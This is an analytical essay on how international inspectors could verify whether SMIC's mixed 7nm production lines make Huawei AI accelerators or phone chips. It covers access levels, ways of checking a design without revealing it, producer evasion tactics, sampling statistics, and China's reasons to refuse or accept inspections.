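Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors look for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories need for the latest chips. SMIC has none, so this test would miss its 7nm lines. They also suggest using a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on output. This would give a rough limit at SMIC. At 165 layers an hour and 60 layers per wafer, a machine running nonstop could process about 2,000 wafers a month, so a plant with 20 machines could make at most about 40,000 a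 month. But the limit covers phone and AI wafers together. Their suggestion to sample chips midway through production is more useful on a mixed line. They propose it to check for agreed control features, but the same samples would also show which chip SMIC was making.

Scher and Thiergart would add a register of production facilities, records of every transfer along the supply chain, and audits of factory inventories. They rate inspection and continuous monitoring of factories as highly feasible within a year, partly because, they say, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. They give no method for separating products within a single facility.

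In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker proposes backing up the instruments on a factory's machines with records of the materials the factory buys and continuous monitoring of its exits. Baker also describes the supply chain as highly concentrated, but these checks don't depend on that. They would work at any known factory if the monitor could identify the product.

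Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient today because of TSMC's dominance, but they don't assess commercial or sovereignty objections. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking new production would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread to more facilities. That is already happening in China, where Hua Hong and plants linked to Huawei are preparing to make advanced chips.

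Of these proposals, only MIRI's directly addresses factories that make both phone and AI chips, and it does so in a few sentences.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What it measures | Error that remains | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | Plants, products on sale, dies in teardowns | Huawei's AI share could be anywhere from about 5 to 71 per cent | Almost none |
| Declared production records | Wafers by design and month, yields, stocks of dies | False entries too small to show up in sales data | Customers' orders and SMIC's yields |
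| Visits with sampled wafers | Whether wafers carry the declared design | Small violations, lookalike dies, undeclared sites | Some die layouts, SMIC's machines |
| Continuous monitoring of masks, batches and exits | Everything made at the monitored sites | Lookalike dies, tampered instruments, undeclared sites | Output, yields and product plans as they change |

A monitor can observe a factory from outside without the producer's consent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to verify that a factory has shut down, but a running factory looks much the same whether it is making Kirin phone chips or Ascend AI accelerators. An employee could reveal more, and Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers.

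A monitor could read the split between AI accelerators and other chips directly from declared records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. SMIC must already have most of this information, and the officials who reportedly ration its wafers may have some of it. A producer could falsify the records, but it would have to make the figures reported by SMIC, Huawei and the packaging plants agree.

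Visits let inspectors compare the records with actual wafers. If each of 60 layers takes about a day, a batch spends about two months on the line. Inspectors making monthly surprise visits would then find almost every batch at least once, as long as they could sample unfinished wafers. SMIC might try to hide batches by moving them during a visit. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's factories, so inspectors would have to treat the pair as one site. In Baker's plan for data centres, inspectors watch the exits of rooms they have not yet searched, and the same procedure would work here.

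Short notice also matters. Baker describes two nuclear inspection agreements, the stronger of which lets inspectors demand access to declared sites within two hours, compared with 24 under the weaker one.

With continuous monitoring, inspectors or their instruments stay at the factory. MIRI cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the exits of certain plants and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles because one person can lift a carrier holding 25 of them, so the monitor would have to check small containers as well as lorries.

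A camera at the exit could photograph every finished wafer. A line that finishes 40,000 wafers a month sends out one every 65 seconds on average, which should be slow enough for one or two camera stations. The photographs would reveal large AI dies, but not AI dies designed to look like phone processors.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a stricter proposal, which is to lock equipment to one approved design until an international representative authorizes another. The proposal is for a security processor, for which a dedicated line might be practical. SMIC's machines switch between many designs, so each machine would need a list of approved designs and a wafer count for each design. This would work much like a log of mask use, but could also stop the machine.

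### Can a monitor check a design without seeing it?

A monitor needs to know whether a die is an accelerator, but Huawei has good reason to keep the rest of the layout secret. Several methods might meet both needs, though none seems to have a published test on 7nm wafers.

One option is to compare the wafer with a chip that anyone can buy. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new devices with known ones as an approximate check, and taking chips apart layer by layer as a precise one. Kirins suit comparison because Huawei sells them in phones. Inspectors could buy a phone, photograph its processor in infrared light through the back of the chip, and look for the same pattern on wafers declared as that Kirin. A match would reveal only what a competitor could learn from the same phone.

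This doesn't work immediately for an unreleased processor. The monitor could seal its images of the new dies and open them when the phone goes on sale. If no phone with that die ever appeared, SMIC would have to explain what the wafers were for. The delay could be many months, so this method would detect a violation without preventing it.

For unreleased chips, Huawei could also commit to a layout without handing it over. It would divide the design file into small squares and give the monitor a cryptographic fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. After SMIC made the wafers, inspectors would choose a few squares at random, and Huawei would reveal only those. A laboratory would check each square against its fingerprint and against the die. Five squares of one square millimetre each would expose less than 4 per cent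 of a Kirin 9030. Companies routinely use fingerprints to protect files, but using them to inspect chip layouts is untested. The monitor would also need a rough map of the whole die, because five matching squares don't show what the rest of the die does.

A sealed computer could examine the full layout and report only "accelerator" or "not an accelerator". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that runs computations without exposing private data. They designed it to check AI workloads, and its use on chip layouts is untested. Both sides would have to trust its hardware and the program that classifies the layouts.

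Scher and Thiergart's alternative needs no new technology. A small team of experts from each country would examine chip designs under strict information security. Huawei would have to trust foreign experts not to pass on what they saw, so this may be the hardest method for it to accept.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists other possible ways to show that a chip matches its design. One is logic encryption, which makes a chip unusable until its owner writes a secret key into it after manufacture. This protects a design from a dishonest foundry, but a monitor has to worry that the designer, Huawei, and the foundry, SMIC, are working together. Another is a public record of each production stage, tied to the tiny physical differences that make each chip unique. This could help a monitor trace a sampled chip back through production, but it wouldn't show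 what kind of chip it was.

### How could a producer hide AI wafers or dies?

**False labels.** SMIC could record an Ascend wafer as a Kirin wafer. Inspectors could catch this by choosing wafers themselves, as with masks, and comparing the dies with the declared design.

**A producer could make AI dies as small as phone dies.** Photographs of the wafer would miss these, but a closer look at the layout would show an unusually large area of matrix units. The monitor could also catch them at the packaging plant. Matching the 800 square millimetres of computing silicon in an Ascend 950 would take almost six dies the size of a Kirin 9030, so finding six declared phone processors in one package would show that they were AI dies. The monitor would therefore have to track both phone dies and AI dies through packaging.

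A producer could hide AI output by reporting good dies as scrap. If SMIC got 64 good Ascend 950 dies from each wafer but declared only 43, it would hide 21,000 working dies across 1,000 wafers. That would be enough for about 8,400 accelerators if 80 per cent of packages worked.

A monitor could detect working AI dies declared as rejects by retesting a sample of the rejects. Of the 143 whole dies on each wafer, SMIC would declare 100 as rejects, but 21 of those would work. Retesting 13 randomly chosen rejects would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one working die. Phone wafers provide another check, because both chips are probably made on the same process, N+3. The declared AI yield implies 0.3 defects per square centimetre, at which about 66 per cent of Kirin 9030 dies should work. If 76 per cent worked, the AI figure would look suspicious, but this wouldn't prove it false, because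 the two designs have different upper layers and defects tend to cluster.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, defective AI chips count as working until the monitoring body certifies their destruction. Applying this rule to dies would remove most of the benefit of falsely reporting them as scrap. Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction or requiring the producer to store discarded chips until they are obsolete.

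**Dies stored without packaging.** A monitor that counts only finished accelerators would miss these. It could keep an account for each design, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

*closing stock = opening stock + good dies made − dies packaged − dies destroyed*

If the store holds fewer dies than the account shows, some have gone elsewhere. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes secure transport for wafers and dies at every step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything missing. Numbered seals on the carriers would save inspectors from recounting every die at each visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 23,000 seals for a similar purpose, according to MIRI.

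**A producer could move production to an undeclared line**, and measurements at SMIC's declared lines wouldn't reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. But a producer might not need to build one, because a known factory that officially made older chips could also have some of the deep-ultraviolet machines that SMIC's 7nm processes use.

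The hidden line could be small. Making 720 wafers a month would take up just over a third of one lithography machine's time, assuming 60 layers per wafer and 165 layers an hour. The line would also need etching, deposition and testing tools, which would make it harder to hide than that figure suggests. Baker's proposed checks include monitoring sales of chipmaking machines and materials, looking for new factories with satellites, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. For SMIC, these checks should also cover older factories that have suitable equipment.

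The nuclear record suggests this is the most serious gap. According to Baker, an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. The IAEA investigated undeclared sites in four countries, in three of them mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

### How many wafers should inspectors sample?

In a hypothetical example, a foundry makes 40,000 wafers a month. It declares 10 per cent as AI wafers and the rest as phone wafers, but 2 per cent of the declared phone wafers carry AI dies.

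If a foundry declares 4,000 AI wafers and 36,000 phone wafers, but 2 per cent of the declared phone wafers are actually AI wafers, it has hidden 720 AI wafers. Its true AI output is then 4,720 wafers, 18 per cent more than it declared. The percentage effect on AI output is nine times the false share because the foundry declared nine times as many phone wafers as AI wafers.

If a share *f* of the phone wafers is false, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one false wafer is

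*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 2 per cent of the wafers declared as phone wafers actually carry AI chips (*f* = 2 per cent), inspectors need to sample 149 wafers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. That is about five a day, or 0.4 per cent of the declared phone wafers. The table shows how the required sample grows as *f* falls.

| False share of phone wafers | Hidden AI wafers a month | Increase over declared AI wafers | Sample for a 95 per cent chance |
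|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 45% | 59 |
| 2% | 720 | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 360 | 9% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 72 | 1.8% | About 1,500 |

The choice of wafers matters as much as the number. If each batch of 25 wafers carries only one product, examining all 150 wafers in six batches provides only six independent samples, and the chance of catching a 2 per cent violation is 11 per cent. Inspectors should instead take one wafer from each of 149 randomly chosen batches.

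The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every AI die they see. If they missed one in ten, they would need to sample 165 wafers instead of 149. If the chosen test could not distinguish AI dies from the dies they were disguised as, no sample would be large enough.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a small violation if they sample repeatedly. With 149 wafers sampled every month, they would have a 26 per cent chance of catching a 0.2 per cent violation in any one month, but a 97 per cent chance over a year. The foundry would have made 864 hidden wafers by the end of that year.

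The 720 wafers hidden each month in the original example would yield about 18,000 Ascend 950s, assuming 64 good dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator and an 80 per cent packaging success rate. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the 950PR, these would have roughly the computing power of 9,000 H100s. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a month's hidden output might go unnoticed even if it were all in one data centre.

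Phone sales would be a poor substitute for sampling. The 720 wafers would have yielded 210,000 to 280,000 processors the size of the Kirin 9030, or about 5 or 6 per cent of Huawei's monthly phone sales in China. Changes in inventory could easily hide a gap that small. But sales figures would expose a much larger lie. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 36,000 wafers would yield more than 10 million Kirins a month, over twice as many as Huawei needs for the 4.6 million phones it sells in China.

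### Why might China or SMIC refuse?

China's reasons have to be inferred, mostly from how other countries have negotiated inspections. Baker finds that nuclear negotiators faced pressure to protect state and commercial secrets, limit costs and disruption, preserve industrial competitiveness and respect national sovereignty. All of these pressures would apply at SMIC.

US sanctions make secrecy more important to SMIC. An inspector would learn which foreign machines SMIC depends on, how well its processes work and perhaps which spare parts it lacks. If US officials got that information, they could target export controls more precisely. SMIC would probably object even to an international inspectorate unless the company could limit what inspectors recorded and whom they told.

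Tracking chips to their final owners would also raise a military objection. Barnett notes that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let them be tracked. A monitor interested only in production could stop at the packaging plant. This would avoid revealing the buyers, but the monitor would not know where the chips went.

MIRI's draft treaty gives China a further reason to refuse, because it would restrict research that improves the manufacture of AI-relevant chips or makes AI chips more efficient. The restriction would apply to every member, but TSMC is ahead of SMIC, so a freeze would preserve SMIC's disadvantage.

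### Why might they accept?

The same draft would halt AI chip production wherever tracking failed, so SMIC would benefit from being able to prove which wafers carried phone chips. Members could trade advanced non-AI chips freely with each other, and trade in AI chips would normally be approved.

Better access to chipmaking machines might be a stronger incentive for SMIC, but the draft treaty doesn't guarantee it. The treaty's executive council would have to approve transfers of equipment for AI chips by consensus, so a single member could block them. China might demand firmer terms in return for inspections.

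China would also gain information, but only if the inspections were mutual. Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that China would learn much more about American chip supplies from inspections of TSMC and its packaging partners than it would have to reveal about its own.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But Baker thinks states will probably tolerate less burden from AI verification than from nuclear weapons verification, because AI security has been a lower priority for them.

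The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and monitoring at SMIC could start small too. A first agreement could cover monthly wafer totals by design and photographs of finished wafers at one plant. Neither would require SMIC to reveal its process recipes or Huawei to hand over a chip layout. Inspectors could use the photographs to detect a wafer of 910C AI chips labelled as Kirin phone chips. Both sides could also learn how much the inspections disrupted production before discussing access to masks or unfinished wafers.
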